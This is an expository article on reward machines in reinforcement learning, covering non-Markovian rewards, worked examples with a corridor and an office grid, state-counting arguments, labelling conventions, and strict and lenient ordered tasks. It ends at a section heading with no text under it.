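# Reward machines: rewards that depend on order, visits and safety, and the product decision process in which the agent acts

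## Rewards that depend on earlier events, and the machines that track them

A reward machine is a finite automaton that issues numerical rewards to a reinforcement learning agent, which tries out actions in an environment and learns from the rewards which actions to prefer. Most reinforcement learning methods assume that the reward for a step depends on that step alone, but in many tasks it also depends on earlier events. For example, a robot that should deliver coffee earns a reward for entering the office only if it has already picked up the coffee. A reward machine changes state when events that matter for the task occur, and sets the reward according to its state. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the name, though the underlying idea goes back to the 1990s.

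### A corridor with two keys and a door

The standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a finite set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ, which is usually a little below 1. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier states do not change the probability of what comes next.

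Take a corridor of five cells in a row.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | key A | door | start | empty | key B |

The agent moves one cell left or right at each step, and stays where it is if it moves against an end wall. It can walk through the door freely, and it collects a key by entering the key's cell. The environment state is only the number of the agent's cell, so it doesn't include which keys the agent has collected. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the door after collecting key A and then key B, and the episode ends. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

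A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, each multiplied by γ once for each step of delay, or r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected return. In the corridor, the quickest success takes nine moves, through cells 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The only reward comes on the ninth move, so the return from the start is γ⁸, or about 0.43 if γ is 0.9. Two wasted moves would lower it to γ¹⁰, or about 0.35.

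A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The corridor's reward is not Markov, as the nine-move walk shows. The first and last moves of the walk are the same step, left from cell 3 onto the door, but the first earns a reward of 0 and the last earns 1. A function r(s, a, s′) has a single value for the step (3, left, 2), so it cannot reproduce this reward. The two moves differ in their history, which is the sequence of environment states and actions so far. An agent that fetches only key B and comes back, through cells 3, 4, 5, 4, 3 and 2, also earns 0 for that step.

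No other reward on cells would ensure that the agent learns the right walk. *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) restates the standard result that, over an unlimited horizon, every MDP has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state. So for any Markov reward on cells, some optimal policy always leaves cell 3 in the same direction. An agent following that policy never reaches key B if the direction is left, or key A if it is right, so it can be optimal for the reward and still fail the task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows more broadly that, for each of three ways of stating a task, there are environments and tasks that no Markov reward function captures.

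The natural fix is to enlarge the state so that it records the agent's progress as well as its cell. Sometimes the addition is small. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, point out that a reward for only the first achievement of a goal needs one extra bit, which records whether the agent has already achieved the goal. But they also warn that building such a state by hand can be very difficult in general, and that every needless distinction makes the problem bigger and slower to solve. They mention a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, and it is not obvious what that robot's state should contain.

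Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sliding Windows*, list three short tasks in which the agent's present location does not settle the reward:

- The agent must collect key A before key B and then go to the door.
- The agent must not enter any cell twice.
- The agent must visit both A and B without ever touching lava.

In all of these, two agents can stand in the same cell, make the same move and deserve different rewards.

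### From finite automata to reward machines

A finite automaton has a finite number of states and may change state after each symbol it reads in a sequence. *Decision-Making with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Camacho, Chen and colleagues, 2017) defines a deterministic finite automaton in the usual way, as a finite set of states, an alphabet of input symbols, a transition function that determines the next state from the current state and the symbol just read, an initial state, and a set of accepting states. The automaton accepts a sequence if it is in an accepting state when the sequence ends.

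In one example, a person must take some medication, but not before lunch. The automaton starts in state q₀ and stays there as long as the person has had neither. Lunch without medication moves it to q₁, where it stays until the person takes the medication. It then moves to q₂, the accepting state, and remains there whatever follows. If lunch and medication arrive in the same step, it goes directly from q₀ to q₂. There is no transition out of q₀ for medication without lunch, so the automaton can never reach the accepting state if the person takes the medication first. The automaton doesn't record when lunch took place or what else happened that day. State q₁ represents every history in which the person has eaten lunch but not yet taken the medication, and this task requires no other information about the past.

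An automaton of this sort gives one output for a whole sequence, whereas a reward machine outputs a reward at every step. Its inputs are events, which are propositions that are true or false at each step, such as "the agent is at key A". The designer chooses a set P of events and supplies a labelling function L, which determines which of them are true at a given step in the environment.

The definition in common use comes from the later journal version of the 2018 paper. There Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a reward machine as a tuple (U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ):

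- U is a finite set of machine states. These are the live states, from which the task can still go on.
- u₀ is the initial state, a member of U.
- F is a finite set of terminal states, none of which belongs to U. The task is over once the machine enters one of them. For a task that never ends, F is empty.
- δᵤ : U × 2ᴾ → U ∪ F is the transition function. The symbol 2ᴾ denotes the collection of all subsets of P, so the function takes the current machine state and the set of events that are true right now, and returns the next machine state.
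- δᵣ is the reward function, and it comes in two forms.

In a simple reward machine, δᵣ : U × 2ᴾ → ℝ returns a number. Suppose the machine is in state u and the agent takes action a, moving from s to s′. The labelling function gives the set of true events, σ = L(s, a, s′). The agent then receives the reward δᵣ(u, σ), and the machine moves to state δᵤ(u, σ).

In the general form, δᵣ : U → [S × A × S → ℝ] gives each machine state its own Markov reward function, which the machine applies to the agent's latest step (s, a, s′). This is useful when the size of the reward depends on details that no event captures. For example, a robot may need to run to a flag as fast as possible and then return using as little energy as possible. A general machine can use two states, one whose function rewards the distance between s and s′ and one whose function penalizes the effort in a. A simple machine would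 need a separate event for every distance and every level of effort.

Simple reward machines are a special case of general ones. To show this, Toro Icarte and colleagues keep a simple machine's states and transitions and let the function for state u return δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). The resulting general machine is always in the same state as the original and gives the same reward for every possible history. In automata theory, a machine whose output depends only on its state is called a Moore machine, and a general reward machine is a Moore machine whose outputs are functions. A simple reward machine is a Mealy machine, whose output depends on both its state and its input, and its outputs are numbers. When the outputs are numbers, a Mealy machine sometimes needs fewer states than a Moore machine.

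A machine with one state can express any Markov reward, because it applies the same reward function at every step. With more states, the reward for the same step can depend on earlier events. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) includes a mining task in which the agent receives 1 for reaching a marketplace if it collected gold earlier and 1.1 if it collected platinum. The paper also notes that a standard reward machine always outputs the same number for a given history, so it cannot represent a reward that varies at random, for instance because of measurement noise. Stochastic reward machines generalise the standard definition to cover such rewards.

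### The office task, one transition at a time

The usual example is a small office laid out as a grid of 12 by 9 cells. The agent moves up, down, left or right. Some cells contain a coffee machine, the mail, an office or a decoration, and four others are labeled A to D. The agent picks up coffee by entering a coffee cell and breaks a decoration by stepping on it. The task is to fetch coffee and deliver it to the office without breaking any decoration.

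This environment has eight events, one per type of marked cell, and the task involves three of them: coffee, office and decoration. The machine needs two non-terminal states, u₀ for "no coffee yet" and u₁ for "carrying coffee". Its terminal states are success and failure.

| Machine state | Events at this step | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | neither coffee nor decoration | u₀ | 0 |
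| u₀ | coffee and no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | failure | 0 |
| u₁ | neither office nor decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | office and no decoration | success | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | failure | 0 |

The machine starts in u₀. It stays there, giving no reward, while the agent walks over empty floor, past the mail, or into the office. The office has no effect yet because the agent has nothing to deliver. When the agent reaches the coffee, the machine moves to u₁, still without a reward. In u₁, returning to the coffee changes nothing, but reaching the office moves the machine to success and gives a reward of 1, the only reward in the task. If the agent breaks a decoration while the machine is in u₀ or u₁, the machine moves to failure and the episode ends.

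Each row's condition is a formula that covers many inputs at once. Eight events can be true or false in 256 combinations, so listing the next state for each combination would take 512 entries for the two live states. Three formulas per state replace that list. For each combination, exactly one of a state's three formulas must be true, or the machine would have two next states at some step, or none.

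In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) trace one walk through the grid. The agent starts at (4, 6), steps left to the coffee at (3, 6), returns to (4, 6), and then goes down through (4, 5) to the office at (4, 4). The sets of true events, counting the starting cell, are none, coffee, none, none and office. The machine begins in u₀, stays there on the first set, moves to u₁ on the coffee, stays in u₁ for two steps and ends in success. If the agent had gone straight down from (4, 6), its last step would still have been from (4, 5) to (4, 4), but the reward would have been 0 because the machine would still have been in u₀.

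In this machine, an agent that breaks a decoration receives no negative reward and only loses the chance of earning 1. *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides by Alechina and Logan, uses a reward of −∞ for the same accident in a version of the task that adds the mail.

### Where the idea comes from

Most later work builds on *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996), which attaches rewards to formulas of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds at different times. The formulas can refer to the past as well as the present, so a designer can reward the property "somebody asked for coffee in the past, and now the robot has coffee". The paper's main result is an algorithm that takes such formulas and a description of the environment and builds an equivalent MDP with a Markov reward, so the designer no longer has to work out by hand which parts of the past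 to store.

Thiébaux and colleagues followed in 2006 with a different, forward-looking logic and the first reported software for solving problems of this kind. In one of their examples, the environment has two states, one where a proposition p is false and one where it is true, and the agent is rewarded only the first time p becomes true. The equivalent MDP has only four states: one for before p has ever been true, one for the moment it first becomes true, and two for everything afterwards.

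Next, Camacho and colleagues translated each formula into a finite automaton, added the automaton's state to the environment state, and gave the reward when the automaton reached an accepting state. Their version splits every time step into three, one for the agent's action, one for updating the automata and one for giving the reward, so it replaces the discount factor γ with its cube root to keep the overall discounting the same. Brafman and colleagues use a more expressive logic, which can describe any pattern a finite automaton can recognise, and build the smallest equivalent MDP. Nangue Tasse and colleagues write the office task as F(coffee ∧ X F office) ∧ G ¬decoration, where F means "eventually", X "at the next step" and G "always". This formula defines success but leaves implicit the stages of the task, which the automaton represents as the states u₀ and u₁.

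Toro Icarte and colleagues observed in 2018 that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. They let the designer write the automaton directly, with rewards on its transitions, and the agent can use it to learn faster. They also argued that this lets a designer reward behaviour to varying degrees in ways that earlier languages could not express. That claim looks too strong for rewards that are plain numbers, at least when compared with the logic that Brafman and colleagues published the same year. For any reward amount, a formula in that logic can describe the set of histories on which a simple machine gives that amount, and a designer can attach the amount to the formula. The more lasting novelty was giving the agent access to the machine.

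The definition has changed since 2018. The 2018 machines have no terminal states, so the office machine has four ordinary states, two of which loop forever with a reward of 0. Rewards are assigned to pairs of machine states, the one before and the one after the transition, and the labelling function takes as input only the environment state the agent has reached. The journal version, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2022, added terminal states, gave the labelling function the whole step as input, and assigned reward functions to single states instead of pairs, which leaves fewer functions to write down. It also tightened the office task. The 2018 machine gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent reaches the office with coffee, even if the same cell holds a decoration, while the revised machine requires that it does not. This change has no effect in the office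 grid, because no cell there has two markings.

Papers still differ in what the rewards depend on. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses rewards that depend on the machine state and the true events, as in the simple machine above. Parac and colleagues use rewards that depend on pairs of machine states, and their machines have exactly one accepting and one rejecting state. The choice of what rewards depend on can change how many states a machine needs. For example, a task that gives a reward of 1 for every visit to the coffee machine, forever, needs only one live state when rewards depend on states and events. It needs two when rewards depend on pairs of states, because the loop from a state back to itself can carry only one reward.

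## Deciding whether a task needs memory, and choosing the events

A task needs memory, meaning a reward machine with more than one state, if two histories can end in the same environment state and the same continuation should earn different rewards after each. A continuation is any further sequence of actions and states that is possible from there. The corridor task needs memory because the step from cell 3 onto the door should earn 0 at the start of an episode and 1 once the agent has fetched key A and then key B. If no such histories exist, each step (s, a, s′) earns the same reward whatever came before it, so the reward is Markov. A machine with one state can then issue it, even if the task sounds history-dependent.

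Comparing rewards on single steps is enough to decide whether a task needs memory. If two histories earn different rewards over the same long continuation, then at the first step where the rewards differ, the same transition (s, a, s′) has two different rewards. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, call this a reward conflict. They look for conflicts in recorded trajectories and, starting with two machine states, add more until no conflicts remain. If the rewards contain no noise, one conflict proves that the task needs memory. Finding no conflicts is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the agent may never have tried the histories that would produce one.

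Similar reasoning applies to behaviour when the rewards are hidden. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, consider an expert whose choices depend only on the environment state and the machine state. If the expert acts differently in the same environment state after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. Identical behaviour does not show that the machine states are the same, because the best action can be the same at two stages of a task.

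### Counting the machine states

Longer continuations matter for working out how many states a machine needs. Suppose the agent can collect each key only once, so taking key B first makes the task impossible to complete. The table gives the total reward that three walks from cell 3 should earn after each of four histories.

| History, ending in cell 3 | Straight to the door | To key B's cell, then the door | To key A's cell, then key B's, then the door |
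|---|---|---|---|
| Just started | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Took key A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Took key A, then key B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Took key B first | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(In the third row, the last walk crosses the door on its first step, so it earns its reward and the episode ends there.)

No two rows are the same, so the four histories need four different machine states. If two histories left the machine in the same state, it would issue the same rewards for the same later events. Four states are also enough, because every history in the corridor matches one of the rows. Three of the states are live and the fourth is a failure state. The last row depends on the designer's choice of rule for key B. If the key stayed in cell 5 and counted whenever the agent came back for it, the last row would match the first, and three states would be enough.

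This way of counting comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about automata that accept or reject sequences. Two sequences are equivalent if adding the same continuation to both always gives two accepted sequences or two rejected ones. By the theorem, a finite automaton can recognise the accepted sequences exactly when there are finitely many classes of equivalent sequences, and the smallest such automaton has one state per class. Half of the proof is the argument above, that sequences from different classes cannot share a state. The other half constructs an automaton whose states are the classes. Adding the same symbol to two equivalent sequences gives two equivalent sequences, so the current class and the next symbol determine the next class, which defines the transition function.

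For example, an automaton can read a binary number digit by digit and accept it if it is divisible by 3. Each new digit turns the number read so far, n, into 2n or 2n + 1, so the automaton only needs to track the remainder of n when divided by 3. There are three possible remainders, so three states are enough for numbers of any length.

Thiébaux and colleagues apply the idea to rewards. They treat two histories as equivalent if both end in the same environment state and every possible continuation earns the same rewards after either one. Each class of equivalent histories is then a state of the smallest equivalent MDP. This MDP is larger than the machine because its states also include the environment state. The corridor has 15 classes while the episode lasts: four each for cells 3 and 4, three for cell 2, and two each for cells 1 and 5. If the events describe each step in full, the machine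 needs only four states, the largest number of classes for any one cell. It can need more if the events are less detailed.

Only continuations that can happen matter, so the environment's dynamics sometimes make memory unnecessary. In one of Thiébaux and colleagues' examples, the agent earns a reward whenever q is true and p was true two steps earlier, which normally requires a record of recent values of p. But if p becomes true while q is still false, no action can make q true, so the record is useless from then on. The memory needed can also be large, since a reward for something that was true exactly k steps ago may need k extra bits, or 2ᵏ classes.

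### What reward machines can and cannot express

Toro Icarte and colleagues use regular expressions to state which rewards a reward machine can express. A regular expression is a pattern built from single symbols by putting patterns in sequence, allowing alternatives, and repeating a pattern any number of times. A reward machine can express any Markov reward, and any reward that distinguishes histories only by a finite set of regular expressions over steps. Finite automata recognise these patterns, so the condition means that histories fall into finitely many classes. A reward that depends on an unlimited count of visits to a cell doesn't meet this condition, but one that counts visits only up to a fixed limit does.

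Thiébaux and colleagues mention a reward for taking equal numbers of steps left and right as another example that regular patterns cannot express. In the corridor, the memory this reward needs depends on what counts as a step. If only moves that change the agent's cell count, the numbers are equal exactly when the agent is back in cell 3, so the reward is Markov. If pushing against an end wall also counts, the surplus of left steps over right steps can grow without limit, and no finite machine can track it.

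Machines can express some rewards that the temporal logic of *Rewarding Behaviors* cannot. Thiébaux and colleagues give the example of a reward for an even number of states in which p is always true. An automaton needs three states for this: even so far, odd so far, and p has been false. Machines are convenient, but they add no power over MDPs. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) note in *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* that a finite MDP with added regular memory can always be rewritten as a larger finite MDP.

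A general reward machine needs only one state to express any Markov reward, but whether a simple machine can do the same depends on its events. Krug and Neider (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* that a simple machine cannot even reward the agent for reaching a particular state unless the labelling function provides an event for that state.

### Tasks with no Markov reward

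The test above requires the designer to know already what reward each history should get. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues start from the behaviour the designer wants and ask whether any Markov reward on the given states would produce it. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. No Markov reward captures the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

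Another example has two states and two actions, and the agent should use each action in exactly one of the states. Two policies do this. If a Markov reward makes both optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the two policies that use one action in both states are optimal too. The history test also shows that the task needs memory, because the right action in the second state the agent reaches depends on what it did in the first, and the state does not record that. A machine with one extra bit can record it and reward the agent accordingly.

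A reward machine does not help with all of the counterexamples. In one, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches. The two policies behave identically, so no reward, even one that depends on history, can rank one above the other.

Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms that decide whether a suitable Markov reward exists for a given task and finite environment, and construct one if it does. They ran one algorithm on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) objects that the 2021 paper gives only counterexamples, without necessary and sufficient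 conditions, and cites three later papers that supply such conditions for particular types of task. The 2021 algorithms can still determine whether a suitable reward exists for a task in a single finite environment.

### Where the memory sits

The result of the test depends on what the environment state contains. Suppose the corridor's environment state recorded which keys the agent holds as well as its cell. The machine would then only have to track the order in which the agent took the keys. Two histories could still end in cell 3 with the agent holding both keys, and stepping onto the door should earn 1 if it took key A first and 0 if it took key B first. So the machine would need two states instead of four, one for a correct order so far and one for failure. If taking key B first also ended the episode, no history with the wrong order could continue, and one state would be enough.

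If touching lava ends the episode, the reward machine doesn't need to record it, because the agent can't earn anything afterwards. If the agent can keep moving but should earn nothing more, the machine needs a failure state, unless the environment state already shows that the agent has touched lava.

Krug and Neider saw this effect when they used an algorithm to learn a machine from experience. The learned machine had one state fewer than the one that generated the rewards. Every episode ends at the goal, and the missing state came after it, so the two machines gave the same rewards on every trajectory that could occur.

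Adding detail to the agent's observation does not always help. In an example from *Neural Reward Machines* (2024), the agent receives an image that shows whether it is on an item now, but not which items it visited earlier. Shehab and colleagues distinguish this need to track progress through a task from the need for memory when the agent cannot fully observe its surroundings. A reward machine is designed to track progress.

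### Choosing events and reading them at the right time

The events must carry enough information for the task. Parac and colleagues require the sequence of labels to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and whether the episode has ended. A designer can check this by applying the same test to events. If two histories produce identical events but should earn different rewards, no simple machine that reads those events can separate them. This assumes that the labelling function makes no mistakes, but real event detectors often make them.

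Papers differ in what the labelling function takes as input. Toro Icarte and colleagues label whole steps (s, a, s′). *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) labels the action together with the state it leads to, and Shehab and colleagues label only the state reached. Labels on whole steps carry the most information. Suppose the agent should earn a reward of 1 for entering the door from the right, which means from cell 3. That reward is Markov, and a one-state machine can express it with a single event for "entered the door from cell 3". If the events only name the cell the agent has reached, the machine needs two states to record which side the agent came from, even though the environment state already contained that information.

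Hahn and colleagues use another convention, in which the reward machine reads the label of s, the state that the agent is leaving. Such a machine registers the door one step late. In the corridor, the reward would arrive on the tenth move instead of the ninth, which lowers the return from γ⁸ to γ⁹, or from about 0.43 to 0.39 if γ is 0.9. If the environment ends the episode at the door, there is no tenth move and the agent never receives the reward.

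The convention does no harm if it is applied consistently and the episode lasts one step longer. Mixing conventions is more dangerous and an easy mistake to make. Hahn and colleagues' own paper uses whole-step labels when it combines an environment with other kinds of automata.

In the simpler task of fetching key A and then going to the door in the next cell, the agent can miss its reward if the program updates the machine state from the cell being left but computes the reward from the cell being reached. When the agent steps from cell 1, where the key is, onto the door, the machine has not yet registered the key, so the reward is 0. On the next step the machine registers the door and moves to success, again without a reward. An agent that first bumps into the end wall does receive the reward, because the machine registers the key during the extra move. If the key and the door were further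 apart, the error would not show up.

Reading the state each step reaches has a gap too, because no step leads to the starting state. Shehab and colleagues add a dummy first step so that the machine also reads the starting state. Without it, the machine would not record that an agent starting on top of a key has the key.

Several events can also occur at once. If one cell held both keys, the machine would read A and B in the same step, and the designer would have to decide whether that counts as A before B. Conditions like the office machine's "office and no decoration" settle these cases. Shehab and colleagues give each state exactly one label, so a cell with two features needs its own label.

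When no event is true, the machine in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) always stays in its current state. The null label in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* also leaves the state unchanged and produces a default reward. This keeps machines small but prevents them from counting steps without events. A deadline such as "within five steps" would need an extra event that is true at every step.

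Finally, an event can stay true while the agent stands still. Suppose the agent earns 1 whenever it is in cell 5. It can stay there by pushing against the end wall and collect 1 at every step, although the designer may have wanted to reward separate visits. An event for "entered cell 5 from another cell" prevents this, but only a label on the whole step can express it. For tasks where the length of a stay should not matter, Shehab and colleagues offer an optional rule: if an event moves the machine from state i to state j, the same event must leave it in j. The corridor's machine satisfies this rule. The rule would be wrong for a task that requires visiting the same cell twice, because the second visit would never count.

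### Machines without a labelling function

Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines need no labelling function. Krug and Neider argue that someone has to write this function for each environment and task, and that standard reinforcement learning environments do not supply it. Each transition in a symbolic machine instead has a condition on the numbers in the environment state, such as 2 ≤ x < 3, which the machine checks against the state the agent has just reached. As in an ordinary reward machine, the conditions must give exactly one next state for every possible input.

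Krug and Neider tested the idea on an office grid of 15 by 11 cells and on a continuous version of it. In one office task, the agent visits two inner offices in order and returns to its starting position, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. In the other office task, it visits three corners in order. A third task modifies Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. In the modified version, the car must climb the right-hand mountain, return to the middle and nearly stop, and then climb the left-hand mountain. They regularly paused training and ran the current policy 20 times, for up to 500 steps each. The score was the average over the last ten such tests, scaled so that 1 is the highest possible reward.

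On the grid, agents with symbolic machines and agents with ordinary reward machines all reached a score of 1, and their results were identical when the random seeds were the same. Ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each environment state and has no record of the past, did worse. So did a deep Q-network, which makes these estimates with a neural network, even though its input included the last 100 states. Those states should have covered all the stages of the tasks, so having the history available was not enough for the network to learn to use it. In the continuous environments, agents with either type of machine scored well but fell short of the optimum.

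The identical scores were expected because replacing each condition with a label turns a symbolic machine into an ordinary one, as Krug and Neider note. The experiments therefore could not have shown faster learning. The symbolic method works with standard environments, but its machine contains the layout of the building. If somebody moves the coffee machine, a symbolic machine needs new coordinates, while a machine that uses the labels "coffee" and "office" still works as long as the labelling function is up to date. A symbolic machine also cannot directly distinguish entering a cell from standing still in it, because its conditions apply only to the state reached.

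## Writing a machine for ordered tasks, such as key A before key B

The corridor task needs three events: A when the agent is in cell 1, B when it is in cell 5, and D when it is at the door in cell 2. The labelling function determines these events from the cell the agent reaches at each step, so B is true on every visit to cell 5. The designer therefore has to decide how the machine should treat a visit to key B before key A.

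### The lenient and the strict machine

The instruction "collect key A, then key B, then go to the door" is ambiguous about what happens if the agent visits key B first. On a lenient reading, the early visit has no effect, and the agent can come back for key B later. On a strict reading, the task fails because the agent has broken the order. The machine for each reading has three live states: u₀ for no progress yet, u₁ for key A collected, and u₂ for key A and then key B collected.

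| Machine state | Events at this step | Next state, lenient | Next state, strict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | A | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | B and not A | u₀ | failure | 0 |
| u₀ | neither A nor B | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | B | u₂ | u₂ | 0 |
| u₁ | not B | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| u₂ | D | success | success | 1 |
| u₂ | not D | u₂ | u₂ | 0 |

The machines differ only in the second row. If one cell held both keys, the first row would apply in both machines, so the visit would count only as collecting key A and the agent would have to come back for key B.

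The door matters only in u₂. A designer might also want to fail any agent that reaches the door before it has both keys. In the corridor that would make the task impossible, because the only way from the start to key A leads through the door.

In temporal logic, the lenient task is

F(A ∧ X F(B ∧ X F D)).

As in the formula for the office task, F means "eventually" (including the present step), X means "at the next step", and ∧ means "and". The innermost part, X F D, means that the agent reaches the door at some later step. The part around it requires the agent to be at key B at some step and to reach the door after that. The whole formula also requires a visit to key A before both. It doesn't forbid anything, so extra visits to key B don't stop the agent from satisfying it.

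The strict task needs one more condition:

(¬B U A) ∧ F(A ∧ X F(B ∧ X F D)).

The symbol ¬ means "not", and p U q, read "p until q", means that q is true at some step and p is true at every step before it. So ¬B U A means that the agent eventually reaches key A and does not visit key B before then.

A designer can easily write the lenient formula when they mean the strict one. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that should visit the kitchen and the office in order. An expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), but a robot that goes to the office, the kitchen and the office again satisfies this formula. Adding ¬office U kitchen rules that out. Menghi and colleagues also examined 441 mission requirements written in ordinary language, nearly all from software that robot developers use, and found most of them ambiguous.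 They offer a catalogue of 22 patterns with ready-made formulas, so a designer can choose between the readings by name.

One of these patterns also forbids the robot to return to a place before it has visited the next one. For the two keys, this adds the condition ¬A U (A ∧ X(¬A U B)), which requires the agent to stay away from key A after its first visit there until it has reached key B. In the machine, the event A would then lead from u₁ to failure. The table compares the three readings on four walks.

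| Cells visited after the start in cell 3 | Lenient | Strict | Strict, with no return to key A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2 | success on move 9 | success on move 9 | success on move 9 |
| 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 2 | in u₁ after move 7 | failure on move 2 | failure on move 2 |
| 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2 | success on move 13 | failure on move 2 | failure on move 2 |
| 2, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2 | success on move 10 | success on move 10 | failure on move 3 |

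In the last walk, the agent just bumps into the end wall once while at key A. Event A is still true after the bump, so the bump counts as a return to key A unless the designer defines the event as entering cell 1 from another cell.

The best walk in the corridor is the same under all three readings, because going to key B first never saves time. The choice of reading matters more while the agent is learning. An agent that wanders right first loses the whole episode under the strict machine, but only four moves under the lenient one. The choice can also determine whether the task is possible in other layouts. For example, if key B lay between the start and key A, no agent could complete the strict task.

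Toro Icarte and colleagues use both kinds of task in their water world, a box in which coloured balls drift and bounce off the walls while the agent steers a white ball. The lenient task "red then green" lets the agent touch anything on the way. The strict task "red strict-then green strict-then blue" fails as soon as the agent touches a ball of any colour other than the next one in the sequence, including colours that play no part in the task.

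### How the number of states grows

If the agent has to collect n keys in a fixed order and then go to the door, the machine only needs to record how many keys the agent has collected. That number runs from 0 to n, so there are n + 1 live states. The strict version adds a failure state, which is not live.

If the agent may collect the keys in any order, the machine has to record which keys the agent has, not just how many. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of n keys, so ten keys need 1,024 live states, compared with 11 for a fixed order.

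No two of the 1,024 states can be merged. If two sets of collected keys differ, then one of them, S, contains a key k that the other, T, lacks. Suppose the agent next collects exactly the keys missing from S and then goes to the door. An agent that started with S now has every key and earns 1, while an agent that started with T still lacks k and earns 0. The two histories earn different rewards over the same continuation, so they need different machine states.

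This argument assumes that the agent can fetch the missing keys without walking over k, which is often impossible in a corridor. With five keys on each side of the start, the agent always holds the nearest zero to five keys on each side, so only 6 × 6 = 36 sets can occur, and 36 live states are enough.

The machine does not have to record the order in which the agent collected the keys. Ten keys can be collected in 3,628,800 orders, and a machine with a separate state for every sequence of keys collected so far would have 9,864,101 live states.

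The same exponential growth appears when a designer builds a large machine from small ones. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) defines the parallel composition of two reward machines, whose states are pairs with one state from each machine. An event moves each machine that has a transition for it and leaves any other unchanged. The composition gives a reward of 1 when both machines have finished. A machine for collecting one key has two states, before and after, so composing ten of them gives 2¹⁰ states. The state with all ten keys is terminal, so to add the door, the designer makes it non-terminal and gives it a transition on D.

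### Tasks with a partial order

Many tasks fix the order of some steps but not others. In a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft, the agent makes a bridge by getting iron and wood, in either order, and then using a factory. A convenient way to write the machine is to make each state a set of finished subtasks. A set respects the order if, for each subtask in it, the set also contains every subtask that must come before it.

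The three subtasks have eight subsets. Three of these include the factory but not both materials, so they violate the order. The other five are the empty set, {iron}, {wood}, {iron, wood} and the complete set. The complete set means success, which leaves four live states.

| Finished so far | Events at this step | Next | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | iron and wood | {iron, wood} | 0 |
| nothing | iron only | {iron} | 0 |
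| nothing | wood only | {wood} | 0 |
| nothing | neither iron nor wood | nothing | 0 |
| {iron} | wood | {iron, wood} | 0 |
| {iron} | no wood | {iron} | 0 |
| {wood} | iron | {iron, wood} | 0 |
| {wood} | no iron | {wood} | 0 |
| {iron, wood} | factory | success | 1 |
| {iron, wood} | no factory | {iron, wood} | 0 |

The final subtask, "use the factory", is finished only if the agent already has both materials, but the factory event is true whenever the agent is at the factory, even without them. The factory therefore appears in the conditions of only one state. If the designer counted the subtask as finished whenever the event occurred, an agent that visited the factory first and collected the materials afterwards would be rewarded.

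In general, the machine has one live state for each set that respects the order, except the complete set. For n keys in a fixed order and a door, n + 2 sets respect the order, so there are n + 1 live states. For n keys in any order and a door, 2ⁿ sets without the door and one with it respect the order, so there are 2ⁿ live states. The next table applies the rule to three of the Minecraft tasks that Toro Icarte and colleagues used.

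| Task | Live states, fixed order | Live states, order as the task requires | Live states, any order before the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge: iron and wood, then factory | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Bed: wood, then toolshed; grass at any time; workbench last | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Gem: wood, then workbench; iron at any time; then toolshed; axe last | 5 | 7 | 16 |

Some of the water world's tasks have no common last step. In "red then green, and blue then cyan", the agent can interleave the two chains freely. Each chain has three stages, which gives nine combinations. One of these is the end, so the machine needs eight live states. A third chain of two colours raises this to 26. A machine for the same six balls in a completely free order would need 63, so even a few ordering rules save many states.

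### The cost of an unnecessary order

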